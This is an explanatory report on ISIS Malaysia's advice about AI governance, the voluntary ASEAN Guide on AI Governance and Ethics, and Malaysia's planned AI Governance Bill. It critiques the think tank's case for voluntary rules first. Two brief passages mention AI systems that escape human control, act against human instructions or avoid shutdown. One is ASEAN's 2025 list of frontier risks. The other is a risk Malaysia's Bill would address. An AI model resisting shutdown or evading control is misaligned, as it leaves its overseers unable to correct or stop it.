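# ISIS Malaysia on AI Governance in ASEAN

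## ISIS Malaysia, its writings on AI and the ASEAN Guide

The Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia is a policy research institute in Kuala Lumpur. Its staff work on foreign policy and security, economics, social policy, climate and technology. They have published advice on how Malaysia should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and how it might do so together with the rest of the eleven-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN has no common AI law. Its main text on AI is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the ASEAN Guide), a voluntary handbook that ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024. In January 2025 they extended it to generative AI, which produces text, images and sound.

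### The institute

ISIS Malaysia says it was founded on 8 April 1983 and describes itself as an autonomous research organisation. A directory entry, On Think Tanks' *Institute of Strategic & International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia*, names its founders as the Government of Malaysia and the scholar Noordin Sopiee, and gives its mandate as advancing Malaysia's strategic interests. In keeping with this mandate, the institute openly presents a Malaysian view of what ASEAN should do when it writes about the region.

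Much of ISIS Malaysia's work is Track Two diplomacy, in which experts unofficially discuss matters that governments are negotiating or may soon have to negotiate, and pass the results to officials. It belongs to ASEAN-ISIS, a network of think tanks formed in 1988 and formally registered with ASEAN. The network's members also include institutes from Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Myanmar, so a proposal can reach officials in several countries before any government has to take responsibility for it.

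ISIS Malaysia (2021) lists a board of directors, an executive chairman's office and a compliance and integrity unit. The institute is a non-profit whose funding is harder to trace, because the visible payments and commissions are for single projects, several of them old. ISIS Malaysia's *Consultancies & Projects* (2009) includes an environmental research project, completed in 1997, that the United Nations Development Programme financed, and a study advising the education ministry on polytechnics. According to the non-profit directory hati.my, the institute also contributed to Vision 2020, the national development programme of the 1990s, and was a consultant on the government's master plan for a knowledge-based economy. These projects show that the institute has long worked with the state, but they do not show what share of its current budget comes from government, companies or foreign donors,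 so they cannot confirm its description of itself as "autonomous".

### The texts on AI

The institute's longest text on AI is the November 2024 white paper *Future of Malaysia's AI governance*. In it, Said and Nabilah (2024) advise Malaysia against hasty legislation and propose new national bodies. Farlina Said was then a fellow in cyber and technology policy at the institute, and Farah Nabilah was an analyst of digital policy and care work.

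In February 2025 ISIS Malaysia published *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks*, a short article by Samantha Khoo, who had assisted with the white paper. It discusses the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia had just offered to lead, and what Malaysia would first have to resolve domestically. Farlina Said returned to the subject in a June 2026 essay, which is attributed to her and not to ISIS Malaysia because another institute published it.

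ISIS Malaysia credits a senior researcher in its climate programme with a paper on the governance of AI infrastructure and its effects on the environment. On 12 and 13 October 2026, the institute held a conference, *Realising an AI nation*, with sessions on technological dependence, AI as an authority in human decisions, and safety governance in ASEAN. Khoo moderated the safety governance session, where one question was whether the lack of binding, coordinated safety rules weakens the region's sovereignty over AI. This question is more pointed than anything in the 2024 paper, though it does not state a position.

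The same few people appear throughout the institute's work on AI. Said wrote the white paper with Nabilah, chaired a panel at the workshop that led to it, and moderated again in 2026, by then as a director. The views on AI attributed to the institute are largely the work of its small technology team, with the chairman's backing in a foreword.

### How the white paper came about

The paper grew out of a workshop on 27 June 2024. ISIS Malaysia organised it with MyDIGITAL, a corporation under the Ministry of Digital, and Microsoft supported it, though the paper does not specify whether this support was financial. ISIS Malaysia's programme for the day lists opening remarks by Microsoft's regional director of legal and government affairs, the institute's chairman and the Digital Minister, Gobind Singh Deo, in that order. Participants split into three groups, on institutions, legal mechanisms and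 the wider ecosystem, and voted on the challenges and solutions they had listed.

Said and Nabilah count 39 participants and name 38. About half of those named came from ministries, regulators and other state bodies, including the communications regulator, the central bank and the Attorney-General's Chambers. Microsoft, the AI company WISE AI and the payments operator PayNet each sent two people. Most of the rest were academics or think-tank researchers. The Bar Council and the Tech Global Institute were among the few civil society organisations represented.

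There were few votes. In the institutions group, a data governance and ethics centre was the top solution with seven votes, and it is also among the paper's recommendations. In the legal group, nobody voted for "new hard law" as an ideal, but the ideals received only three votes in total, so little can be concluded from this.

After the workshop, Adilah Junid of Microsoft Malaysia and three staff of the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which MyDIGITAL hosts, commented on the paper. Both organisations had something at stake. The paper describes Microsoft as investing US$2.2 billion in Malaysian data centres and cloud services, and a company in that position benefits from advice to go slowly on legislation. The paper's chart of Malaysian agencies puts the Ministry of Digital at the head of AI governance.

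Even so, the paper does not read as a sponsor's brief. In his foreword, the chairman, Mohd Faiz Abdullah, complains of big technology companies' "self-serving tendencies". The paper says any legal framework for AI accountability should bind the government too, unlike Malaysia's data protection act, which exempts it. The legal group's favourite solution, with six votes, was standardised transparency in place of trade secrets, which a software company is unlikely to want. The paper is best read as a consultation among insiders. It is good evidence of what Malaysian officials and their partners would accept in mid-2024, but much weaker evidence that voluntary rules work better than binding ones. Microsoft is also not the only company close to the institute's AI work. The 2026 conference included a visit to Huawei's AI laboratory and speakers from Huawei and Alibaba, and a Microsoft executive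 moderated one session.

### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN's Charter, in force since 2008, bases decisions on consultation and consensus. In practice, officials work on a text until no member state objects, rather than putting it to a majority vote. ASEAN has no legislature that could enact a regional statute. If consensus fails, the leaders of the same governments may decide at their summit how to make the decision.

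One reluctant member can therefore delay a text or weaken it. On AI, the members differ widely in wealth, expertise and existing law, so a non-binding document is the easiest kind for all of them to accept. The ASEAN Guide is voluntary partly because of this procedure, whatever the merits of voluntary rules for AI.

Said and Nabilah supply a useful vocabulary for placing such a document. Soft law consists of guidelines, recommendations and best practices that bind nobody, while hard law consists of treaties, statutes and regulations that a state can enforce. Cutting across that division are three approaches that they take from a longer list by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture:

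- A principles-based approach states general aims, such as fairness or transparency, and leaves the practice to guidelines. Malaysia's National AI Roadmap, with seven principles of its own, is an example.
- A risk-based approach sorts AI systems by the harm they can do and sets stricter duties for the riskier ones, as the European Union's AI Act does.
- Sectoral governance leaves oversight to the regulator of each industry. Malaysia's Securities Commission, for instance, has written AI principles into its technology-risk guidance for capital markets.

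The ASEAN Guide combines several approaches to AI governance. It is soft law that starts from principles, grades AI systems by risk and leaves each industry's existing rules in place.

### What the ASEAN Guide contains

ASEAN wrote the Guide mainly for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI (systems that predict, recommend or classify) for commercial and non-military uses. It distinguishes developers, who build a system, from deployers, who put it to use, and most of its advice is for deployers. Singapore's influence is clear in the risk questionnaire at the back, which is adapted from one by Singapore's data protection commission, and in the case studies, where three of the six organisations are Singaporean.

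Seven principles come first.

| Principle | What ASEAN advises |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when AI is in use, on what data and for what purpose; give reasons for its decisions that they can follow |
| Fairness and equity | Test regularly for bias and correct it; train on diverse, representative data |
| Security and safety | Assess risks before release; guard against attacks; let people step in to prevent harm |
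| Human-centricity | Design for people's benefit; avoid manipulative design; consider the effect on jobs |
| Privacy and data governance | Control who can use data and when; comply with data protection law |
| Accountability and integrity | Assign responsibility for each stage; record and correct errors |
| Robustness and reliability | Test that the system copes with faulty or unexpected input |

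The practical part of the Guide covers internal governance, the degree of human involvement, how the system is run over its life, and communication with those it affects. The degree of human involvement depends on risk. A deployer rates how probable and how severe harm would be, then picks one of three arrangements. With a human *in the loop*, the system only recommends and a person decides. With a human *over the loop*, the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene, as the driver of a partly self-driving car does. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts alone with no override, as when a shopping site recommends products.

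The ASEAN Guide sets no numerical boundaries between risk levels and leaves each sector to define "harm" and decide how to calculate it. Its advice on human oversight is also inconsistent. One passage recommends a human in the loop where severity and probability are both high, while another calls for tight human control where either is high. A deployer whose system fails rarely but disastrously could therefore justify either of two oversight arrangements.

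Suppose a bank wants to use AI to screen home loan applications. It would first write down the purpose, check that AI serves it, and name the managers responsible for the system, perhaps through its existing risk committee. It would then assess how much harm the system could cause. A wrongful refusal can prevent a family from buying a house, and the system will screen thousands of applicants, so the bank would have good reason to keep a human in the loop. The system would produce a score, and a loan officer would make the decision. The officer has to understand which factors produced the score. ASEAN warns of "rubber stamping", where people approve outputs out of habit because the system is usually right.

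If past lending favoured some groups, a model trained on that data will tend to do the same. ASEAN advises against basing decisions on gender or ethnicity but encourages firms to use those attributes when testing the results, so the bank may need to hold information that its model must not use. It should also look for stand-ins for these attributes, such as a postcode that correlates with ethnicity. A refused applicant should get a reason they can understand, such as the Guide's example, "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower", and a way to request a review. The bank should keep checking the model as borrowers and the economy change. If it bought the system from a vendor, it would need a contract that obliges the vendor to supply the necessary information.

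A bank that ignored all of this would face no penalty under the Guide, but it would still be subject to its financial regulator and to data protection law, which the Guide expressly leaves unchanged.

The ASEAN Guide recommends that national governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote tools that help firms apply the Guide, and raise public awareness. It does not recommend that they pass an AI law or create a regulator. At the regional level, it proposes setting up a working group on AI governance with members from every ASEAN state, adapting the Guide to generative AI, and compiling case studies.

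### The 2025 expansion

The adaptation came within a year, but ASEAN addressed the expanded guide to a different audience, policymakers at the regional level, and left out recommendations to national governments. The expanded guide repeats six risks from the 2024 text: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, infringement of intellectual property, leaks of private data, and the spread of bias. It also adds "frontier" risks from highly advanced models, including help with biological or chemical weapons and systems that escape human control or pursue harmful goals. ASEAN judged in January 2025 that such models were not yet widespread in the region and placed these risks under "future consideration".

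The recommendations cover nine areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (ways of tracing whether a person or a machine made something), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. Most propose future work for ASEAN, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, developing tests that reflect the region's languages and cultures, or bringing national AI safety institutes together to share research. If the bank in the example added a chatbot for borrowers, it would find some general advice, such as limiting the bot to its intended subject and testing it against hostile prompts. It would have to wait for fuller operating guidelines, because the expansion only recommends that ASEAN write them. This text is also voluntary for member states.

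### What the institute has written about the Guide

ISIS Malaysia has written very little about the ASEAN Guide in these publications. In the white paper, Said and Nabilah give the Guide one timeline entry, for its launch in February 2024, and do not discuss its contents. Their appendix on the workshop introduces Singapore's AI Verify testing toolkit, the Hiroshima Process and the Global Partnership on AI, but does not mention the Guide. The programme that ISIS Malaysia gave participants listed the EU, China, Singapore and Hiroshima as possible models, but not the Guide, which ASEAN's ministers had endorsed four months earlier. ISIS Malaysia's February 2025 article opens with the digital ministers' meeting in Bangkok but mentions neither the Guide nor its expansion.

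The white paper and the Guide both favour testing tools, human oversight and outside standards, but this resemblance may come from common sources, since both draw on AI Verify, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's ethics guidelines. The "seven principles" that Said and Nabilah want to put into practice come from Malaysia's roadmap, and the "National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics" they praise are also Malaysian, despite having almost the same title as ASEAN's. The institute's case for voluntary rules therefore rests on its reading of other countries' laws and of Malaysia's experience, and includes no assessment of how ASEAN's voluntary guidance has worked.

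## Why it advises voluntary rules first, and how it reads EU and Chinese law

In the white paper, Said and Nabilah base their case for voluntary rules on history. They argue that the countries now leading in AI built an industry first, then agreed on ethical principles, and legislated last. Malaysia has only begun building its industry, so they advise it not to rush into legislation.

### The argument from history

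They start in 2016 and divide the years since into overlapping periods.

| Period | What governments did | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Built markets and infrastructure | China's three-year "Internet Plus" AI plan; British funding for 5G and fibre networks |
| 2017–2019 | Funded research and trained specialists | Canada's research clusters in three cities |
| 2017–2018 | Opened up data and protected privacy | Germany's data-sharing platforms; the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
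| 2018–2021 | Agreed on ethical principles | Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (2019); UNESCO's recommendation (2021) |
| 2022–2024 | Regulated | China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes; the EU's AI Act |

Said and Nabilah place Malaysia in this history using a 2024 study by the market research firm IDC, which assessed how ready companies, government and society were for AI. IDC put Malaysia and Indonesia among the "AI explorers", the lowest of four classes. Said and Nabilah conclude that Malaysia should first work on skills, research, data sharing and adoption, while a task force identifies the harms that need a law. They warn that legislating sooner could produce ineffective rules, unsettle businesses and stifle competition.

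The history does not fully support the conclusion, because binding law appears in every period. The GDPR became law in 2016 and replaced a 1995 directive, so European companies had legal duties over personal data throughout the years of industry-building. South Korea extended its sex crime laws to deepfakes in 2020, in the middle of the "ethics" period. Only laws written specifically for AI came late. Even if all binding law had come late, that would not show that the leaders succeeded because of the delay.

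Malaysia may be a beginner at making AI and still a heavy user of it. IDC's classes measure readiness, and much of the white paper's argument is about becoming a producer of AI. But Said and Nabilah also cite a Microsoft and LinkedIn survey that put AI adoption in Malaysia at 84%, against 75% worldwide. Harm to the public depends mostly on use, so having a young industry is a reason to spare local start-ups from heavy duties, but only a weak reason to leave users unprotected.

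### Existing law and sector regulators

The advice is not to leave the law alone. Said and Nabilah want Malaysia to repair statutes it already has, and they name several gaps:

- The Personal Data Protection Act 2010 (PDPA) exempts the government. They recall an Australian scheme from 2015 that automated debt collection and wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people. A Malaysian agency running such a scheme would not answer for it under the PDPA.
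- The Road Transport Act 1987 settles responsibility and insurance after an accident, but leaves liability unclear when the vehicle drives itself.
- The child protection statutes and the penal code do not protect people well enough against deepfakes.

ISIS Malaysia looks to each industry's regulator for new duties and cites two Malaysian precedents. One of them, cybersecurity, fits well with its advice to start with voluntary rules. A 2008 policy began with trust-building and shared warnings between government and the operators of critical infrastructure. In 2010 the cabinet required those operators to meet an international security standard, and in 2013 a directive further defined their roles. A Cyber Security Act followed in 2024, sixteen years after the policy.

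In data protection, by contrast, Parliament passed the PDPA first, and industries such as telecommunications then turned its seven principles into codes of practice. Although a statute backed these codes from the start, Said and Nabilah concede that recent changes to the PDPA show a need for more than self-assessment. The second precedent therefore supports regulating by sector, but not introducing voluntary rules before binding ones.

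### The EU and China as comparators

Said and Nabilah place countries on a spectrum from soft law through "transition" to hard law, with the EU at the hard end. Its AI Act bans systems of "unacceptable" risk and requires assessments, transparency and human oversight for high-risk ones. Providers of limited-risk systems must tell people they are dealing with AI. For minimal-risk systems, the white paper lists only general principles, which are voluntary under the Act.

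They see these classes as the result of a six-year process in which Europe decided what threatened its values, driven partly by an ambition to lead on global ethical standards. Because assessing risk is "a domestic exercise", they argue, Malaysia should draw up its own list. This is a good argument against copying the Act, but it does not show that Malaysia's list should be voluntary. They also summarise the high-risk class imprecisely by including manipulation in it. The Act bans certain manipulative systems outright and reserves "high risk" mainly for AI in regulated products and in listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

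The white paper lists China as in "transition", together with Canada and Japan, because China "has drafted an AI law". Scholars wrote that draft, and it was not a government bill. China already had binding rules, however. Since 2022 companies have had to register certain algorithms with the state and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Since January 2023 providers of deepfake tools have had to label their output. The white paper cites both sets of rules as examples of the "hard laws for AI" that began to emerge from 2020. "Transition" therefore fits China only if it means moving from several narrow regulations to one general statute. This matters for Malaysia because China's example shows that a government can impose binding rules on companies for one known harm at a time, without waiting for a comprehensive act.

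The three "transition" countries have since gone different ways, which one could not have predicted by placing them on a line from soft to hard law. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Japan passed its act in May 2025, but the act mainly promotes research and use and sets no fines for companies. China has added further specific rules, including compulsory labels on AI-generated content from September 2025.

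The EU's experience further supports the institute's position. The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for some systems until August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. A well-staffed regulator had passed a law before it could apply it, which is close to what Said and Nabilah mean by haste.

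### Does data protection law show the cost of regulating?

Their main evidence that hard law has drawbacks is the GDPR. They write that it raised awareness of data rights to 69% of those surveyed, but hurt innovation and mainly benefited large firms. They support each part of this claim with one endnote.

The 69% comes from a survey by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. Said and Nabilah give no earlier figure, so the number is not evidence of an increase. Making people aware of a right is also only a small part of a data protection law's purpose.

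As evidence of harm to innovation, the ISIS Malaysia paper cites a 2019 study for the claim that large companies' anti-competitive behaviour led start-ups to build features that would make them attractive to buy. But the study, *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation* by Martin, Matt and colleagues, examines how firms respond to data protection law. Martin and colleagues interviewed nine German start-ups and ten lawyers, investors and other advisers, and identified six responses, none of which is building for acquisition. Three hold innovation back: dropping products, giving up on founding a company, and collecting so little data that some products become hard to develop. Three encourage it: redesigning products to comply, selling compliance tools to others, and buying from European suppliers. Four of the nine start-ups had abandoned products or features, and one estimated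 that it had dropped 20% of its serious ideas. Martin and colleagues found the net effect on innovation hard, perhaps impossible, to determine.

They found that before the GDPR, Germany had strict data protection law but hardly enforced it. As one lawyer put it, "there were many rules, but no one cared". Firms worked in legal grey zones, and outside a few markets there was little demand for products that complied. Once large fines became possible, business customers began to insist on compliance, and a market for privacy tools developed. Voluntary guidelines without penalties may well have the same weakness as the old German law.

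The source cited in the third endnote, on large firms, comes closer to supporting its claim, but it is narrower than the claim. In *GDPR Myopia*, Geradin, Karanikioti and Katsifis argue that the regulation strengthened large online platforms "in certain markets" and gave them a reason to deny rivals data. They focus on digital advertising, where a few platforms hold most of the data anyway. They also credit the GDPR with protecting people better.

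Work published after the white paper gives the institute's conclusion better support. In February 2026, Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed the economic research in *Innovation and the GDPR*. They had expected modest effects but found a significant negative effect on balance, worst for young and small firms. In yearly surveys by a German industry association since 2020, at least 56% of responding companies said the GDPR had made innovation projects fail or stopped them from starting. Studies of investment found that monthly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 22 to 25% relative to the American trend.

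Researchers who have measured innovation directly have mostly found small effects from the GDPR. In one German dataset, total innovation held steady up to 2020, while sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9% and sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Martin and von Grafenstein also reject some well-known results. One widely cited study attributed the disappearance of a third of the apps in Google's store to the GDPR, but Google was purging low-quality apps at the time.

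So the GDPR probably did reduce innovation, though the white paper's own sources do not establish this. The lesson for Malaysia is less clear. The GDPR is a principles-based law backed by fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and Martin and von Grafenstein found that this produced "paralysis more than flexibility". Martin would loosen the rules on using data, while von Grafenstein would keep most of the substance and reduce the legal uncertainty. On either view, a short, precise prohibition might cost companies less than seven principles backed by penalties.

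### Where governance should begin

Both voluntary and binding rules need to define what they cover. Said and Nabilah compare definitions of AI from the EU, Britain, Japan and the OECD, and propose that governance should start at AI that can infer from data, affect "virtual and physical domains", and train other systems. They say this could cover a chatbot that deduces customers' identities, or AI that manages critical infrastructure.

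Suppose the bank from the earlier example puts a chatbot on its website to answer borrowers' questions. The chatbot infers, because it works out replies from patterns in data, and its effects are virtual, because it produces text on a screen. But it does not train other systems. The bank or its vendor might use the chat logs to train a later model, but people would be doing that training, and the chatbot would only supply data. Read strictly, the threshold excludes a kind of system that is offered as an example of meeting it.

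| System | Infers from data | Virtual and physical impact | Trains other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | Yes | Virtual only | No |
| Model that scores loan applicants | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Deepfake generator | Yes | Virtual only | Not normally |
| AI controlling a power grid | Yes | Both | No |

The third condition is the most restrictive, since hardly any system in ordinary use meets it. It may come from a misreading of the EU's AI Act, which describes systems that derive models from data. That means the systems learn, not that they teach other systems. The second condition is also stricter than its source, because the OECD definition that Said and Nabilah quote covers "physical or virtual environments". The Australian debt scheme might fail even the first condition, as it relied on a fixed calculation that averaged people's yearly income.

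A looser reading that requires only one of the conditions would cover the chatbot, but also every spam filter. The usual solution is to define AI broadly and let the duties depend on how it is used. Malaysia's government has since chosen this approach. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), the proposed law would apply to any system that "incorporates, applies, or is enabled by" AI, whether standalone or part of something else. This would clearly include the bank's chatbot.

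### Should ASEAN have binding rules?

ASEAN members could adopt binding AI rules only through an agreement that each then wrote into national law. They have done this for trade, so the procedure allows it. The argument for binding rules on AI is that the same few foreign companies supply all eleven countries. A common minimum standard would give small states more weight in dealing with those companies, and people's protection would depend less on which country they live in.

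Defenders of a light regional text usually argue that all members can accept it and still go further at home. A treaty negotiated by consensus might require only what the least willing member would accept, and then be hard to amend. These arguments support the ASEAN Guide as a starting point, but they do not show that companies follow it.

Evidence from Malaysia suggests that this is the weak spot. *Leading regional AI governance* (2025), from the Malaysian civic technology group Sinar Project, finds that the national framework has broad ethical principles but "urgently needs to provide operational assurances". KPMG, a consultancy that sells such assurance, reached a similar view about businesses. Its *From capacity to capability* (2026) finds that most large Malaysian organisations already have AI policies, and some can show that they comply in their flagship projects, but far fewer can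 show that their controls work continuously across all the AI they use.

The institute could reply that Said and Nabilah do not oppose shared AI law in principle. They write that AI law "should be harmonised, similar to global IP standards", although only one participant at their workshop voted for cross-border legislation. They also ask for transparency reports to sector regulators and independent assessments, which would answer part of the complaint about assurance. The institute could add that regulators can already punish a bank that misuses AI. But that reply fails for products that no sector regulator covers, such as companion chatbots, which are among the products that now most worry Malaysia's government.

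### Vietnam and Malaysia turn to statute

National parliaments in the region are passing binding rules. Vietnam, which the white paper's comparison of countries omits, passed an AI law in December 2025. The law sorts systems by risk and took effect on 1 March 2026. Systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. The institute's consultation showed some support for such delays, with "long lead time for some policies" coming second among the legal solutions, with three votes.

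Malaysia is moving more slowly. In September 2024 its science ministry issued national guidelines that companies could adopt voluntarily. A year later the Digital Minister, Gobind Singh Deo, was promising a law. In The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025), he also described PDPA amendments on automated decisions and profiling, and a new Cybercrime Bill that would cover deepfakes. But in spring 2026 MyDIGITAL, the corporation that had organised the 2024 workshop with the institute, was still seeking bidders to develop the AI Governance Bill, according to its *Request for Proposal (RFP)*.

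The National AI Office published a consultation paper on 10 July 2026. The law firm Rahmat Lim (2026) describes a national baseline of principles combined with duties that grow with risk, and explains the purpose as a shift from voluntary guidelines to "legally enforceable accountability". Ministers and officials have since filled in parts of the plan:

- High-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, as the minister said in The Star's *Gobind* (2026).
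- Developers of chatbots for children would have to design them for safety at the outset, reassess the risks regularly and screen out harmful material, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026).
- The Bill would address AI that acts against human instructions or avoids being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. ASEAN had left such risks for "future consideration" in January 2025.
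- A reporting system for AI incidents would help the government to see patterns of risk and adjust its safeguards, as the minister told parliament on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

The government had not yet tabled the Bill at that point. In September the minister had given the first quarter of 2027 as the latest date for tabling it, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026).

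Malaysia is mostly following the white paper's sequence. Voluntary guidelines came first, followed by work on existing statutes and a public consultation. The Bill will be tabled more than two years after the white paper. It also keeps a role for sector regulators. Xinhua reports that the Bill's mechanisms would run through existing channels, with the health ministry handling mental health and the women and family ministry handling social protection.

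Said and Nabilah, however, wanted Malaysia to keep a record of harms first and use it to decide where it needed hard law. Under the government's plan, the law would create the reporting system, and the proposed AI safety institute is still in development. There is a practical case for passing the law first, since companies have little reason to report their own failures until a law requires it.

Vietnam's law is harder to reconcile with the advice, but it does not refute it. Said and Nabilah wrote for Malaysia, and they never specified how mature an industry must be, or how well a state must understand the harms, before legislation is no longer hasty. Without that threshold, people can dispute whether almost any date is too early. Vietnam will offer a better test from March 2027, when the first of its grace periods ends and companies there must comply, while Malaysian companies will at most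 be preparing to comply.

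## Gaps in skills, research and regulatory capacity

A law like Vietnam's protects people only if officials can tell when a company has broken it. In her February 2025 article for ISIS Malaysia, Samantha Khoo doubts that many ASEAN governments could. She argues that governments in countries where few people and firms use AI know little about it and may struggle to recognise harms such as biased decisions, data breaches and identity theft. Many member states also lack the research facilities, specialists and legal frameworks to audit AI systems whose owners keep the workings secret. Safety practices would then vary between countries, which Khoo thinks could alienate key contributors to a regional scheme and damage its credibility.

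Suppose the bank that screens loan applications bought its scoring model from a foreign vendor, and the model marks down applicants from certain districts. No single applicant can see this, but a regulator can detect it in an audit by comparing the bank's approval rates between districts, which requires a legal right to the data and a competent statistician. Finding out why the model does it, and whether the vendor's correction works, requires testing the model itself, which takes the vendor's cooperation and much rarer skills. A country may therefore be able to detect a biased system years before it can work out why the system is biased.

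Khoo's link between using AI and recognising its harms is plausible but does not hold for every harm. A fraudster abroad can use a deepfake to steal from people in a country that hardly uses AI, and the victims will notice the missing money. Her argument is most convincing for harms that show up only in aggregate, as in the bank example.

### What the rankings and counts measure

Khoo gives no figures for individual countries, but several organisations have published some. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks 195 governments on AI readiness, and Cruz's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) gives the latest ranks for all eleven ASEAN members. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* describes the state of AI policy in December 2025 and cites Boston Consulting Group estimates of the specialist workforce. The law firm Drew & Napier updated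 its data protection guide, Lim and Alfred's *Data Protection and Cybersecurity Regulation in Southeast Asia*, in July 2026.

| Country | Readiness rank (of 195) | AI policy | AI specialists per 1,000 workers | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | Established framework | 3.5 | 2012 |
| Thailand | 32 | Strategy adopted | About 0.2 | 2019 |
| Malaysia | 37 | Established framework | 0.5 | 2010 |
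| Indonesia | 42 | Strategy adopted | About 0.2 | 2022 |
| Philippines | 49 | Strategy adopted | About 0.2 | 2012 |
| Vietnam | 57 | Established framework | About 0.2 | 2025 |
| Brunei | 94 | No final strategy | No figure | 2025 |
| Cambodia | 118 | No final strategy | No figure | Draft |
| Laos | 130 | No final strategy | No figure | Electronic data only, 2017 |
| Myanmar | 173 | Early discussions | No figure | Partial, 2017 |
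| Timor-Leste | 180 | Not assessed | No figure | None |

The specialist figures are the most relevant to Khoo's argument, and they show a gap between Singapore and the other members as much as between richer and poorer members. Singapore's share of specialists is seven times Malaysia's and more than seventeen times Thailand's. The figures cover the whole workforce, so they measure the pool from which a regulator must hire, in competition with banks and technology companies.

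The readiness rank is only a rough guide to regulatory capacity. Oxford Insights combines 69 indicators in six areas: policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. None of the six separately measures a regulator's ability to test a commercial system. The Philippines scored 84.50 out of 100 for policy capacity but 48.11 for infrastructure and 42.46 for development and diffusion. One Filipino consultant told Cruz that in remote provinces and small firms AI exists mainly "in press releases and pilot projects". Vietnam ranks below five of its neighbours, yet it passed a comprehensive AI law before any of them did.

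Comparing ranks over time is riskier still, because Oxford Insights changed what its index measures in the 2025 edition. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) explains that the index used to assess how governments deploy AI in public services, and now assesses how well placed they are to use it for long-term public benefit. Malaysia stood 23rd of 193 in the 2023 index that Said and Nabilah cite, and 37th two years later. AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) reports that Cambodia climbed from 145th to 118th in a single year. Some of this movement may come from the new method.

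Data protection laws can give officials the right to ask what a company does with personal data, including the data behind an AI system. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have a general law, but only the authorities in Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore have enforced theirs for more than ten years. Lim and Alfred describe the others as still setting up authorities and detailed rules. In Myanmar, key sections of the privacy law were out of force from 2021. Lawyers generally understand that these sections came back into force under the government that took office in April 2026, with broad national security exceptions.

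Government rules cause some of the shortage, and changing them would cost far less than training a generation of engineers. The OECD finds that Laos, Myanmar, Cambodia and Brunei have the highest barriers to foreign AI specialists, although at least the first three are among the ASEAN members that most need them. Cambodia's average tariff on goods needed for AI exceeded 10% in 2022, compared with an ASEAN average of about 3.6%.

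### Malaysia's own gaps

Malaysia is a useful test case because it is better equipped than most of its neighbours. Farlina Said examines it in a June 2026 essay in Nachiappan's *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, a collection from the National University of Singapore's Institute of South Asian Studies and the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation. She credits Malaysia with a strong industrial base. It is the world's sixth-largest semiconductor exporter and does about 13% of global chip assembly, testing and packaging.

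Its record in AI itself is weaker. Said reports that Malaysia ranks 26th of 36 countries in the *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Malaysia did well on responsible AI and internet speed, but produced few AI publications, citations, grants and open-source projects. The tool combines 42 indicators, and Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) mentions journal articles, private investment and AI laws passed among them. The ranking measures how much AI activity a country has, not how well it can supervise that activity. It also depends on weights that users can change and on the small number of countries compared, which may partly explain why Malaysia looks weak here but fairly strong at 37th of 195.

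Research spending is a firmer indicator. Malaysia spent 1.04% of GDP on research and development in 2018, 0.95% in 2020 and 1.01% in 2022. The goal for 2030 is 3.5%, more than three times the 2022 share. Said points to the structure of the economy, in which micro, small and medium firms make up 96.1% of business establishments and few of them can afford research. The figures are weak evidence about AI laboratories because they cover research of every kind, but a country that trains few researchers will also have few people to audit AI.

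Said cites a report by the state agency SME Corp which found that over 60% of Malaysian businesses are still at a basic level of digitalisation, although 93.1% have internet access. This can be reconciled with the white paper's 84% AI adoption rate if employees use chatbots that their employers have never assessed. Said and Nabilah cite evidence of this from the same Microsoft and LinkedIn research, which found that 78% of people worldwide who use AI at work bring their own tools, and 52% are reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. Khoo expects familiarity to grow with use, but employers and the government learn little about the risks from use that people conceal.

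Malaysia is also short of the people Khoo's argument depends on. Software developers and data professionals have appeared on its list of critical occupations in most years since 2015. Said and Nabilah write that a safer AI environment needs people who can audit the technology, and that senior staff are especially scarce. They fear emigration will worsen the shortage. A new AI faculty at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia and a talent plan running to 2030 should help, but graduates need years of experience before challenging a large vendor.

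If Malaysia still has these gaps after three decades of digital policy, Laos or Timor-Leste cannot expect to close theirs soon by the same route. Investment in data centres will not close the gaps either. Malaysia has attracted about US$25 billion of investment in AI-ready data centres, roughly half the ASEAN total by the OECD's figures, but has only one AI specialist per 2,000 workers.

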